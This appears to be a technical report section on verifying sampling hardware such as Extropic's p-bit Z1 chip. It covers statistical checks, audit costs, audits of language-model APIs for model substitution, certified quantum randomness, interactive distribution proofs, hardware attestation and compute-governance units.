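If the verifier can predict the direction of the error (a chip that runs too hot, for example, makes positive correlations smaller), it can add up the z values themselves instead of their squares. It can then detect a shift of only 0.005 standard errors in the predicted direction. A lasting fault also shifts the averages in the same way at every step, so averaging each parameter's differences over 100 audited steps makes the check ten times as sensitive if the parameters change little between those steps.

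The check doesn't cover errors that involve three or more p-bits but leave every average and pair correlation correct. Such errors hardly matter for this purpose, because contrastive divergence computes its update only from the averages of single p-bits and connected pairs.

Correlated p-bits make the check weaker. Suppose the million z values come in groups of 100 that always move together. There are then only 10,000 independent values, so the standard deviation of the sum is ten times as large and the smallest detectable shift rises from 0.084 to 0.27 standard errors. A verifier that wrongly assumed independence would also reject about three in ten honest runs. It can avoid this by measuring how much the sum varies between several batches of its own samples.

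Slow mixing increases the standard errors. If successive readouts have a correlation of 0.9 that decays geometrically, 1,000 of them carry as much information as 53 independent ones, and the detectable error in each average grows from 0.004 to about 0.016. The starting states also matter. On the ring with couplings of 2, short runs from the all-up state stay there, whereas runs from random states end up in both valleys. If the operator used one kind of start and the verifier used the other, their pair correlations would match but their averages for single p-bits would not, even though the operator did nothing wrong. The verifier therefore has to start its simulation from the states the operator recorded.

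In practice, the chip's inaccuracy limits the check more than sampling error does. A p-bit whose probability is off by 0.05, the typical error on X0, has an average spin off by 0.1. That is 25 times the smallest error the combined check can detect, so a test without a tolerance would reject every chip of this quality, even if its operator were honest.

Amico and colleagues explain that when a model is trained on the chip itself, its parameters partly compensate for the chip's errors. If one coupling is five per cent too weak, training may raise its programmed value by about five per cent. The model then works well on that chip, but a perfect simulation of the programmed values samples from a different distribution. The verifier should therefore simulate the chip's actual couplings, if it has measured them.

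### What the verifier's simulation costs

Extropic plans to build a cluster with a billion p-bits in 2027, which would take about 3,700 Z1 chips. To simulate one p-bit update, an ordinary computer has to multiply 16 neighbours' values by their couplings and add up the results, which takes about 32 operations. Assume a GPU with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second and a power draw of 700 watts, roughly the figures for Nvidia's H100. Keeping up with the whole cluster would then take:

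| Sweeps per second | Operations per second | GPUs at peak speed | GPUs to audit 1 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 3.2 × 10¹⁶ | 32 | 0.3 |
| 10 million | 3.2 × 10¹⁷ | 320 | 3 |
| 50 million | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | 1,600 | 16 |

These figures are optimistic because they leave out the random numbers and the function σ and assume that the GPU never waits for data. If each coupling takes two bytes and must be read from memory for every update, a GPU that reads 3 terabytes per second can update only 94 billion p-bits per second, about 1/330 of the peak figure. The slowest case in the table would then need over 10,000 GPUs. The verifier can avoid most of this slowdown by simulating hundreds of independent runs of the same model at once and using each coupling it reads for all of them. Extropic offers early access to GPU simulators of the Z1, but its announcement doesn't include their speed.

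The energy comparison is less favourable to the verifier. At peak speed, the GPU uses about 22 picojoules for each simulated update. Amico and colleagues estimate that the Z1 uses 7 femtojoules, about 3,000 times less. Simulating one per cent of the updates would therefore take about 30 times as much energy as the chips used for all of them, and this ratio grows with the chips' energy advantage. The absolute amounts are small. At a million sweeps per second, the cluster's sampling would use about 7 watts and the audit about 220.

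Extropic's best-known estimate of that advantage is higher still. In *An efficient probabilistic hardware architecture for diffusion-like models*, Jelinčič, Lockwood and colleagues (2025) calculated that a chip of this kind could generate small pictures of clothing with about 10,000 times less energy than a GPU. They compared models of similar quality, each running on the hardware that suits it, whereas a verifier has to make the GPU imitate the p-bits. They estimated the chip's energy use from simulations and physical models. Amico and colleagues' more detailed estimate of the chip's energy use for the same workload is 9.8 times as high, which would reduce the advantage to about 1,000.

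A verifier can audit less than one per cent of a run, because its chance of catching an operator that falsifies steps depends mainly on how many steps it checks. If the verifier can use a tenth of the energy that the chips use for sampling, it can simulate about one step in 30,000. A month of training at one update per second has 2.6 million steps, which allows 86 checks. The probability of checking at least one false step would be 0.99 if the operator falsified five per cent of all steps, but only 0.08 if it falsified one in a thousand.

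### Denoising models

After training, the operator uses the model to generate outputs. A single Boltzmann machine is a poor choice for pictures because one that represents them well mixes very slowly. Jelinčič and colleagues call this the mixing–expressivity tradeoff. They address it with the denoising thermodynamic model, which generates a picture in two to eight easier steps.

For training, software flips some of a black-and-white picture's pixels at random and repeats this until only noise is left. A separate Boltzmann machine learns to undo each round of flips. To generate a new picture, the chip starts from random pixels. In each step, it clamps one group of p-bits to the current noisy picture, samples a cleaner picture on a second group, and uses hidden p-bits to represent dependencies between pixels.

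A coupling connects each noisy pixel to the corresponding cleaner one. If a round of noise flips a pixel with probability q, the right strength is ½ ln((1 − q)/q), which is 1.1 for q = 0.1. This coupling makes the step easy to sample. Suppose four pixels form the strongly coupled ring, with its two equal valleys, and the noisy picture has three pixels up and one down. At q = 0.1, the couplings to the noisy pixels make the all-up state 81 times as likely as the all-down state. The all-up valley therefore dominates, and a run that starts from the noisy picture is already in it.

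This also helps the verifier, because the missing modes that defeat many statistical tests are less of a problem within each step, and the operator can log the intermediate pictures using little energy. Amico and colleagues consider a model with 4,900 p-bits per step, 834 of which hold the picture, and 250 sweeps. They estimate that a step uses 15.6 nanojoules and that reading out the 834 p-bits takes about 1.4 nanojoules.

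The log contains only one output for each noisy picture, so the verifier can't estimate the distribution for any particular input. It can use ranks instead:

1. It picks a logged step at random and simulates 100 outputs from the same noisy picture.
2. It computes some score for each output, such as the number of white pixels, and finds the rank of the operator's output among the 100.
3. It repeats this for many steps. If the chip works as declared, all ranks are equally likely.

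If a fault raises the score by a tenth of its standard deviation, the average rank shifts by about 2.8 percentage points. Detecting this shift at five standard deviations takes about 2,600 logged steps. Simulating 100 outputs takes about 4 billion operations, so even at one per cent of its peak speed, a GPU could check all 2,600 steps in about a second. But a rank test can detect only errors that affect the chosen score, so the verifier should use several different scores.

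### How errors combine over many steps

The verifier wants to know how far the distribution of the final pictures is from the declared one. Amico and colleagues' bound limits the KL divergence between them to the sum of the steps' average KL divergences. If each of eight steps has an average divergence of at most 0.0025, the total is at most 0.02, which limits the total variation distance to 0.1. But the bound requires a limit on the divergence of each step's whole distribution, which the ranks of a few scores don't provide. The verifier would also need tests of single updates and a bound that connects those tests to the joint distribution.

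For some programs, the accumulated error grows more slowly than the sum of the errors from each step. Amico and colleagues describe each step by a contraction coefficient ρ, which limits the fraction of a difference between two input distributions that remains after the step. If every step adds an error of at most 0.01 in total variation distance and ρ is 0.5, the accumulated error never exceeds 0.01/(1 − 0.5) = 0.02, even after a thousand steps. Programs that mix quickly behave like this because the effect of their inputs fades with each step.

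This effect helps little with denoising models. The couplings that keep each picture close to the previous one also preserve earlier errors. With hundreds of pixels, two very different noisy pictures hardly ever lead to the same cleaner picture, so ρ is close to 1 and the verifier has to rely on the sum.

Errors accumulated in one of Amico and colleagues' simulations, which moves a single particle around a 5 × 5 grid in 60 layers of small random operations. After translation for the Z1, the typical operation was at a total variation distance of 0.096 from the intended one. The translated operations sometimes created a second particle, and the average number of particles rose steadily above one. Retraining the operations on the inputs they actually receive, and then training them all together, reduced the error in the final positions by nearly a factor of 100.

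With joint training, an operation can learn to compensate for errors in earlier operations, so the final result may be accurate even though single operations differ from the customer's program. A verifier that compared each step with that program could reject a run whose output is good. The verifier should compare the steps with the parameters loaded on the chip, and use the final output to judge how well the translation works.

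### Audits of language-model services

Auditors have tried output-only checks on real providers of language models. Like a verifier of sampling hardware, they must judge whether random outputs come from the declared model. Such checks are also useful for detecting accidental faults. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that went unnoticed for weeks, although they affected 16 per cent of requests to one model at their peak.

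Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) proposed an early method in *Model Equality Testing*. They collect responses from a provider and from a trusted copy of the model, and count how many tokens match, position by position, between pairs of responses. If the two sources have the same distribution, responses from different sources match as often as responses from the same source. With 25 prompts, ten responses to each and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the test typically detected compressed or watermarked models 77 per cent of the time. It was much less sensitive to a small reduction in numerical precision. In the summer of 2024, it flagged 11 of 31 services that offered Meta's Llama models, and each audit cost less than a dollar.

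*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applies this test to resellers that claim to provide access to official models. At one of them, the outputs sold as GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini both differed detectably from the official ones. According to the paper, passing the test doesn't certify a service, because the result covers only the samples tested.

Later methods are designed to get more information from each request. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) introduces the rank method described above for pictures. The method takes one response per prompt from the provider and ranks it among, typically, 100 responses from a trusted copy of the model.

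Chauvin and colleagues instead look for prompts where the model's two most likely next tokens are almost tied. At the lowest temperature setting, a tiny change to the model can break the tie and change the output. To find such prompts, they send random ones three times each and keep those that get different answers. For most of the services they tested, this took fewer than 1,500 requests. They tried the method on 131 services and report that it detects changes for a thirtieth of the cost of the next best output-only method. The method compares a service with its own earlier behaviour, so it can't show whether the model was the right one to begin with.

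P-bits are also most sensitive to faults when their probability of being 1 is near one half. Suppose a p-bit's coupling to a neighbour is set to 2 but is actually five per cent too weak. With that neighbour clamped at +1, the fault lowers the p-bit's probability of being 1 from 0.982 to 0.978, and detecting this at five standard deviations takes about 29,000 readings. If the verifier adds a second neighbour, also clamped at +1, with a coupling of −2, the two influences should cancel and the probability should be one half. The fault now lowers it to 0.45, which takes about 2,500 readings to detect.

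All these tests become weaker when honest providers differ among themselves. Providers choose different temperatures, add their own instructions, or discourage repetition, and an auditor has to accept all of this. *API-TAIL* (2026), a method from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, addresses the case in which a provider answers only some requests with a cheaper model. It measures how surprising each response is to the declared model:

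z = (surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation.

Surprise is the negative logarithm of the response's probability. The method first finds the one temperature at which the batch's z values sum to about zero, which removes most of the effect of the provider's settings. It then counts the responses with z above 3. The alarm threshold comes from running the declared model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

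With 200 requests, about 20 of which went to the cheaper model, *API-TAIL* detected the main substitutes in 33 to 100 per cent of simulated audits, depending on the model and the length of the responses. Its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9 per cent on 26 services believed to be honest. The matching test and the rank test, with thresholds that accepted the same legitimate configurations, never detected the substitution in the settings where the paper compares them. But *API-TAIL* detected none of the ten-per-cent substitutions, even with 400 requests, when the substitute was the previous version of a Qwen model, served by its developer with default settings.

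A verifier of sampling hardware could borrow this approach. It would fit one effective temperature to a batch of readouts and look for readouts whose energies are unusual at that temperature. That could reveal an operator who runs the declared program 90 per cent of the time and one that needs less computation the rest of the time. But the fit would hide a real temperature error, so the contract would need a separate limit on temperature. An auditor can calculate the exact probability of every response from a language model, whereas a verifier of p-bits would have to estimate the expected energy and its spread by simulation.

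Karvonen and colleagues point out that all tests of this kind leave a provider more freedom than a shared seed does, because many ways of producing text lead to statistically indistinguishable outputs.

### Performance on held-out data

Another option is to test the finished model on data that the operator didn't use for training. Honest runs that end with different weights should still perform about equally well. Whitelam's simulated computer, for example, recognised 91.7 per cent of the digits in a standard test set of 10,000. The random choice of test digits gives this figure a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points. If an operator declared this training method and delivered a model with 85 per cent accuracy, something would have gone wrong.

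The test also covers problems the step-by-step checks miss. Every update can follow the declared rule even if the learning rate is too high, the training data are poor or the model is too small. To prevent the operator from training on the test data, the verifier has to keep them secret until the operator has committed to the final parameters.

Jelinčič and colleagues evaluate picture generators with the Fréchet inception distance. An image-recognition network extracts features from generated and real pictures, and the distance measures how much the averages and correlations of those features differ between the two sets. An operator could score well by returning stored training pictures, so the verifier should also check for copies.

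Good performance doesn't show how the operator trained the model. The operator could have used more data than it declared, trained for ten times as long, or copied the parameters from someone else. It could also have trained the model in a digital simulation, as Whitelam did, and loaded the result onto a chip. To find out how much computation or which data went into a model, a treaty inspector needs the records of the training steps.

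## What can be proved when the operator may be dishonest

The records of a run come from the operator, who may have invented them. An operator that hands over samples makes three separate claims:

- The samples follow the declared distribution.
- Physical noise produced them, freshly, during the declared run.
- The hardware did the declared number of sweeps and no other work.

Different users need different claims proved. A customer who buys pictures needs only to know that they came from the right distribution. A lottery needs fresh randomness that nobody could have known or chosen in advance. A treaty inspector needs to know how much work the machines did. The statistical tests covered so far provide evidence about the distribution, but almost none about where the randomness came from or how much work was done.

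### Why a simulation passes every test

An operator can replace the chip with a GPU that simulates the update rule and takes its random bits from a pseudorandom generator. Cryptographers call a generator secure if, for every efficient test T,

|P(T accepts generated bits) − P(T accepts truly random bits)|

shrinks faster than any power of 1/k as the seed length k grows. Oded Goldreich's primer *Pseudorandom Generators* describes the standard kind as one that fools any feasible procedure.

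This definition also rules out any efficient test that separates a perfect chip's samples from simulated ones. If such a test existed, someone could feed any stream of bits into the simulation and test the resulting samples. The test would accept samples made from truly random bits, because they would have the declared distribution, as a perfect chip's do, and it would reject samples made from generated bits. The simulation and the test together would distinguish generated bits from random ones, which no efficient procedure can do if the generator is secure. Nobody has proved that secure generators exist, but most of modern cryptography depends on them.

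A verifier with unlimited computing power could still tell seeded readouts from truly random ones. A 256-bit seed can produce at most 2²⁵⁶ of the 2²⁶⁹'⁵⁶⁸ possible readouts of a full Z1, so the verifier could try every seed and check whether one produces the readout, though no real computer could finish that search.

Standard test suites for random numbers are much weaker than "every efficient test". The American standards agency NIST (2010) publishes a well-known suite and warns that no set of statistical tests can absolutely certify a generator. *SP 800-22 and GM/T 0005-2012 Tests* (Saarinen, 2022) points out that even the weakest pseudorandom generators easily pass that suite. Passing it therefore doesn't show that a chip's noise is physical.

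Real chips differ from a perfect simulation because their p-bits are inaccurate. A verifier that knows a particular chip's errors could notice that simulated samples are too accurate to have come from it, unless the operator has measured the same errors and added them to its simulation.

Even if the chip's noise is real, the operator could reuse old samples, or run the chip many times and submit the result it likes best. An operator who can freely choose the random outputs could also use them to carry hidden information.

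### How quantum computers certify randomness

The operators of some quantum computers can use random circuit sampling to prove to a distant customer that the output contains fresh randomness. The customer sends a circuit, a randomly chosen sequence of operations on n qubits, and the quantum computer runs it and reads out n bits. The circuit determines the probability p(x) of each of the N = 2ⁿ possible outputs x.

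The customer later calculates these probabilities on an ordinary supercomputer and scores the outputs it received with the linear cross-entropy benchmark, or XEB:

XEB = N × (average of p(x) over the returned outputs) − 1.

Suppose a tiny circuit has four outputs with probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. Someone who guesses at random returns outputs with an average probability of 0.25 and scores 0. An honest sampler returns the likely outputs more often, so their average probability is 0.365 and the score is 0.46. In large random circuits the probabilities are more uneven, and honest sampling scores about 1.

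A high score alone doesn't prove that the device sampled. In the small example, a device that always returned the most likely output would score 1, more than twice the honest score. *Tight Query Lower Bounds for Quantum Sampling* (Bhateja, Esmaili and Mantri, 2026) gives a score of about 41 for this trick with 60 qubits, although the output would be completely predictable. The customer therefore has to send a new circuit each time and set a deadline too short for a classical simulation to find the likely outputs.

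Bhateja and colleagues also prove that an efficient quantum device can't beat the honest score by a fixed amount if it can use the circuit only by running it as a sealed unit. Doing so would take on the order of N^(1/3) runs, or about a million for 60 qubits. They also prove that, for the main kinds of circuit access they study, an efficient device that scores very close to the honest value must produce almost n unpredictable bits per output.

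Liu, Shaydulin and colleagues (2025), in *Certified randomness using a trapped-ion quantum processor*, carried out the protocol over the internet with a 56-qubit machine made by Quantinuum:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Outputs accepted, one per circuit | 30,010 |
| Average response time | 2.154 seconds (limit 2.2) |
| Time to simulate one circuit on the Frontier supercomputer | 100.3 seconds |
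| Outputs scored | 1,522 |
| XEB score | 0.32 (limit 0.3) |
| Certified randomness | 71,313 bits |

A dishonest operator can save time by only partly simulating a circuit, but the score falls in proportion. In 2.2 seconds, Frontier, then the world's most powerful supercomputer, could reach a score of about 0.02. A machine four times as powerful could reach 0.09, still far below the limit.

The score is an average, however, so a cheat could take some outputs from a better quantum computer and simulate the rest. Liu and colleagues allow for this by assuming the cheat owns a perfect quantum computer and wants to use it as little as possible. Each genuine output then counts for 55 bits, so the certified total corresponds to only about 1,300 of the 30,010 outputs.

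Scoring 1,522 outputs for verification took about 1.4 × 10²³ operations, or about 35 hours at the 1.1 × 10¹⁸ operations per second that the group measured across several supercomputers. Harder circuits would make cheating less practical, but the customer couldn't check their outputs either. In *Quantum computational advantage in random-circuit sampling on IBM superconducting quantum computers* (2026), an IBM quantum computer took 22 seconds to produce a million samples from a 78-qubit circuit. The classical computation is estimated to take more than a million years on Frontier, so the experimenters estimated the machine's accuracy indirectly.

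A later experiment shortened the deadline instead. In *Certified randomness amplification by dynamically probing remote random quantum states* (2025), Liu, Niroula and colleagues sent a 64-qubit circuit one layer at a time and held back the final layer, which determines how the machine measures its qubits. A dishonest operator can't usefully start simulating the circuit before that layer arrives. Once it was sent, the machine answered in 30 milliseconds on average and scored 0.586. Light travels about 9,000 kilometres in that time, so the answer must have come from within 4,500 kilometres.

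All of this assumes that nobody has a much faster way to simulate the circuits. *Further Statistical Study of NISQ Experiments* (2025) rejects certified randomness because experimenters often infer the quality of large circuits from small ones, and because someone may have simulated the small circuits classically. The first objection has little force against the 56-qubit experiment, because the group scored the full-size circuits directly. But a secret, much faster simulation method would defeat the protocol, and no one has proved one impossible.

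### Verifiable random sampling

In these experiments, only the customer knows that it chose the circuits at random and that the answers arrived on time. Researchers at the bank JPMorganChase, which also took part in both Quantinuum experiments, have designed a version that outsiders can check. Yeoh, Rethinasamy and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling*, use a blockchain, a public ledger that grows by one block at a time:

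1. The client derives the circuits from a hash of the latest block, which nobody could have predicted.
2. The quantum provider runs the circuits and must post its outputs within the time between blocks.
3. The verifier computes the score and accepts the first valid record after a time that it fixed beforehand, so nobody can run the protocol many times and choose the best result.
4. The verifier combines the outputs with a second random input, which stays secret until the provider has posted, to extract almost perfectly uniform bits.
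5. Rejection sampling converts the uniform bits into samples from the wanted distribution.

Rejection sampling proposes an outcome uniformly at random and keeps it with a probability proportional to its probability under the target distribution. It would keep about 23 per cent of proposals for the four-p-bit ring with couplings of 0.5, but almost none for large networks with uneven distributions.

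A customer could instead use the certified bits as the random numbers in an ordinary simulation of the network. But one sweep of a full Z1 with p-bits near one half uses about 270,000 random bits, nearly four times as many as the 56-qubit experiment certified in total, so the customer would have to use a few certified bits as a seed and generate the rest from it.

### Whether a deadline could work for p-bits

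A deadline helps only if the chip the operator claims to use is much faster than any substitute. At its top advertised speed, a Z1 would take at least 5 microseconds to run 250 sweeps and produce one readout. Simulating those sweeps takes about 2 billion operations, which a GPU running at its peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second could do in 2 microseconds.

A GPU couldn't reach that speed on a single run, because the 500 block updates have to happen in order. If coordinating each update took one microsecond, the run would take 500 microseconds, a hundred times as long as on the chip. But a GPU can work on many independent runs at once. At peak speed it would produce about 460,000 readouts per second, more than twice the chip's 200,000, so a deadline for a large batch would not rule out the use of even one GPU.

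A deadline for a single run would have to be a few microseconds long. Light travels 1.5 kilometres in 5 microseconds, so the verifier's equipment would have to be within 750 metres of the chip to allow for the round trip. The verifier also couldn't send new couplings as the challenge, because Amico and colleagues recommend loading them no more than about once a second.

Longer runs would make it easier to tell the chip from the GPU by timing, since ten million sweeps would take the chip 0.2 seconds and the GPU 20 seconds. But once the process has mixed, a few hundred sweeps may give practically the same distribution as ten million, so a dishonest operator could stop early. To prevent this, the verifier would need a program that still hasn't mixed after ten million sweeps. The verifier would then have to simulate all ten million sweeps many times to learn which distribution to expect.

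Even a deadline too short for any GPU to meet wouldn't prove that the randomness is physical, because an engineer could build the same network of p-bits with digital shift registers in place of the noise sources. Such a chip might use more energy, but there is no known reason it would have to be slower. Liu and colleagues state that classical computation alone can't produce certified randomness, and p-bits are classical devices. A p-bit chip's lead in speed and energy use is a matter of engineering, and a competitor's next chip could remove it.

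### Proofs about distributions

Computer scientists have also studied how a powerful but untrusted party, the prover, can help a verifier check a claim about a distribution. For sampling hardware, the prover would be the operator. *Proofs of Proximity for Distribution Testing* (Chiesa and Gur, 2017) introduced the subject. In its simplest protocol, the operator sends a description of the whole distribution. The verifier checks that the described distribution has the claimed property, then draws its own samples to test whether the description is accurate. For N possible states, the test takes on the order of √N samples, whatever the property.

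The operator's description can greatly reduce the number of samples needed. Estimating the entropy of a distribution over N states, for example, takes on the order of N/log N samples without it. Ignoring constant factors, that is about 76,000 samples for 20 p-bits, compared with about 1,000 with the description. The description is long, however, because it lists a probability for every state.

*Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proofs for Distribution Properties* (Herman and Rothblum, 2023) reduces the communication to about √N as well. Its protocol covers properties that don't depend on the states' names, such as entropy and the number of states that occur. The verifier builds a list by secretly tossing a coin for each item to decide whether to add a sample from the distribution or a state chosen uniformly at random. The operator receives the list and has to supply information about how probable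 the states are, without knowing which source each item came from.

The secret coins make lies detectable because they hide from the operator which listed items are samples from the distribution and which are uniformly chosen states. Suppose the operator labels some states as twice as probable as the average. Among the listed items with that label, samples should outnumber uniformly chosen states by two to one. If the labels are false, the operator can't reliably make the ratio match them. Du, Tankala and colleagues (2026) note in *Differentially Private Verification of Distribution Properties* that the best known protocol without secret coins for such properties needs about N^(2/3) samples.

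*How to Verify Any (Reasonable) Distribution Property* (Herman and Rothblum, 2024) extends the method to any property that a computer can decide in reasonable time from a full description of the distribution. The protocol takes four messages and about √N/ε² samples, where ε is the error to detect. It assumes that the operator can't find two inputs with the same hash. An honest operator needs about N samples to prepare its answers.

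For sampling hardware, √N samples is still far too many. Ordinary identity testing needs the same number, about 10¹⁵ for 100 p-bits even before dividing by ε². Chiesa and Gur prove that no protocol can do better when the claim is that the distribution is uniform. There is only one uniform distribution, so the verifier could work out an honest operator's answers itself. Any protocol that needed fewer samples could therefore be run without an operator, giving an identity test that is known to be impossible. The same argument applies to a declared p-bit distribution, because the biases and couplings determine an honest operator's answers. The operator could at most reduce the verifier's computation.

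Canonne, Polgar and colleagues (2026), in *Verification of Statistical Properties*, show that the limit also holds with several provers. They avoid it by having the operator prove a different claim, that its distribution is far from uniform, which requires a number of verifier samples that doesn't grow with N. For example, the verifier can show the operator either a sample from the distribution or a uniformly random state, chosen secretly, and ask which it is. If the distance from uniform is 0.5, an operator that knows the distribution can be right 75 per cent of the time. If the distribution is uniform, no operator can do better than guessing. For a p-bit chip, this would prove with few samples that the output isn't uniform noise, but not that it follows the declared distribution.

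More powerful access to the sampler can also reduce the number of samples. *Interactive Proofs For Distribution Testing With Conditional Oracles* (Biswas, Bun and colleagues, 2025) lets the verifier restrict the sampler to any two states and see how often each comes up. The number of queries then grows only as a power of log N, but the operator still has to send about √N states. Clamping also can't restrict a chip to two states that differ in many variables.

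All these protocols assume that the verifier can draw samples it trusts. An operator who supplies the samples can draw them from a simulation of the declared distribution while the chip does something else. The protocols can therefore verify only the claim about the distribution, not any claim about noise or work.

### Seeds that neither side controls

An operator willing to give up physical noise can make every draw checkable. The two sides first choose a seed together:

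1. The operator and the verifier each pick a random number and publish a hash of it.
2. Once both hashes are public, they reveal the numbers, and each side checks the other's number against its hash.
3. They add the numbers, discarding any overflow, to get the seed.
4. The operator generates all the random bits for the run from the seed.
5. The verifier replays randomly chosen parts of the run and compares every bit.

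If at least one side picked its number at random, neither could have predicted or chosen the seed. Yeoh and colleagues propose the same construction for a lottery, in which the players and the lottery operator commit to secret numbers and then jointly compute their sum.

With hashing alone, the party that reveals last already knows the seed and can refuse to continue if it dislikes the outcome, so the contract should count a refusal as a failed check. Each run also needs a different stream of bits, or an operator could present one run's samples as another's. The parties can get these streams by combining the seed with a run number.

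This prevents the operator from trying many seeds and keeping the best result. It also removes the free choice an operator could use to hide information in the samples, at least in the parts of the output that the verifier checks. But the operator must use a digital generator for all of its real work, which on a Z1 would require new circuits and extra energy.

The replay also can't show which machine did the work, because a GPU and a seeded p-bit chip that follow the same rule to the same precision produce identical bits.

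### Evidence from outside the samples

The verifier needs evidence about the machine to learn about noise and work. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of such evidence for AI data centres: security features inside the chips, external taps on the data links, external sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Their research concerns sites with thousands of high-end AI chips, and some of the methods work better than others for a chip that uses less than a watt.

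Attestation means that a chip signs statements about itself with a secret key. A Z1 with such a key could sign its serial number, a hash of the loaded parameters and a hash of each batch of readouts. This should be simpler than on a GPU, which can run any code, because a Z1's behaviour depends on its biases and couplings, plus a few settings such as the clamped p-bits and the number of sweeps. The parameters are about 4.5 million numbers, or 4.5 megabytes at one byte each. A tap on the chip's interface could also record them all, and the verifier wouldn't have to work out what an unknown program does.

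Manufacturing differences could help identify a chip. Some security circuits, called physically unclonable functions, turn these differences into a fingerprint. P-bits have similar differences, since each needs its own control voltage to give the same probability. But Yeoh and colleagues point out that the user of such a fingerprint has to trust whoever first recorded it, and that attackers have used machine learning to imitate these circuits. An operator that had measured its p-bits' errors could likewise reproduce them in software.

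The samples don't reveal how many sweeps the chip ran, but the chip could also count them and sign the total. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews similar counters for AI chips. Nvidia's H100 already counts its floating-point operations, but Nvidia designed the counters for debugging and software can access them, so a dishonest operator might alter them. One proposed secure design uses blocks of fewer than 40,000 transistors each, and putting one block on a Z1 would add about one transistor for every seven p-bits. A sweep counter could be simpler than a counter of floating-point operations, because every sweep of a Z1 updates the same p-bits.

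A count of sweeps wouldn't reveal a second program running on unused p-bits, so the verifier should also check that the signed parameters contain nothing undeclared. The counters would take time to develop and deploy. Ansari cites an estimate that secure features for AI chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and four more years to become widespread.

Power measurements are less useful for checking sampling chips because the chips use so little power. By Amico and colleagues' estimates, a Z1 running a million sweeps per second uses about 2 milliwatts for sampling. Skipping nine sweeps in ten would save less than that, which would be hard to detect when Extropic specifies only that the chip's total power is below one watt. Detecting hidden sites by their power use would be harder still. Ansari notes that training the language model BLOOM used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an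 average of 150 kilowatts. The 3,700 chips in Extropic's planned cluster would use less than 4 kilowatts, about as much as five H100s. Their host computers would add to this, but ordinary computers are common, and their power use doesn't reveal what they are connected to.

A power limit can still show that a GPU didn't produce the samples. Suppose the chip sits in a sealed box that receives one watt. Even at peak efficiency, a GPU would need about 6 watts to simulate a Z1 at a million sweeps per second, and about 300 watts at 50 million. A GPU inside the box therefore couldn't keep up. The verifier would also have to monitor the data links, because the operator could otherwise compute the samples elsewhere and send them in. Each readout is 34 kilobytes, so a tap could detect large numbers of them entering the box.

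This doesn't exclude a specialised digital chip with a pseudorandom generator inside the box. To rule that out, inspectors would have to open some boxes and examine the chips. They could compare the circuits with the published design, or take randomly chosen chips to their own laboratory and measure the noise directly. Baker and colleagues list comparing a scanned chip with its design as an unsolved research problem. The Z1 consists largely of repeated cells, which might make it easier to examine than a GPU. After the inspection, seals would have to show whether anyone had changed the hardware. Ansari argues that seals that reveal tampering are a more realistic standard than tamper-proof hardware.

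Interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering work the same way for any kind of chip, but they matter more for sampling chips because these are easy to hide. All 3,700 chips together would cover about half a square metre.

### Work without floating-point operations

Legal limits on AI training usually count floating-point operations, the additions and multiplications that GPUs do. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ of them. A p-bit adds up its neighbours' influence as an electrical signal and does no floating-point operations. If a model were trained entirely on p-bits, a literal count would include only the host computer's operations.

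Regulators could count the operations that a simulation would need, about 32 for each update of a Z1 p-bit. By that count, a cluster of a billion p-bits would reach 10²⁵ operations in about ten years at a million sweeps per second, or in 72 days at 50 million. But the count depends on conventions. Because a p-bit's neighbours have only two possible values, a program can replace each multiplication with a choice between adding and subtracting, which halves the count.

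Energy would be a poor substitute because an energy limit designed for GPUs would allow about 3,000 times as many updates on p-bit chips. At peak efficiency, a GPU uses about 1.9 million kilowatt-hours for 10²⁵ operations. The equivalent number of p-bit updates would use about 600 kilowatt-hours for sampling, a sixth of what BLOOM's training used in a day.

The p-bit update is a more direct unit. The verifier can calculate the number of updates by multiplying the number of active p-bits by the signed count of sweeps. The limit would have to state the number of connections per p-bit, because updating a p-bit with 16 neighbours takes more computation than updating one with four. Chips like CN101, which move continuous values in small random steps, would need a different unit.

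Governance researchers have begun to discuss this problem for neuromorphic chips, which imitate nerve cells and compute with brief electrical spikes. In *Governance at the Edge of Architecture*, Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal (2026) argue that limits counted in floating-point operations don't fit these chips. Manufacturers have reported performance in different units, such as synaptic operations per second, joules per inference and spikes per neuron, so the chips could not be compared. Kashif and colleagues also warn that inspectors can't rely on the weights staying fixed, because some neuromorphic chips keep learning while in use. That problem doesn't affect the Z1, whose parameters come from a host computer that can record them.

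The paper doesn't propose a unit for p-bits, and the on-chip meters that Ansari describes count floating-point operations. Even with an agreed unit, regulators wouldn't know where to set the limit. Experience with GPUs gives them a rough idea of how capable a model trained with 10²⁵ operations can be. They have no comparable experience with p-bit updates, because no one has yet trained a large model on this hardware.
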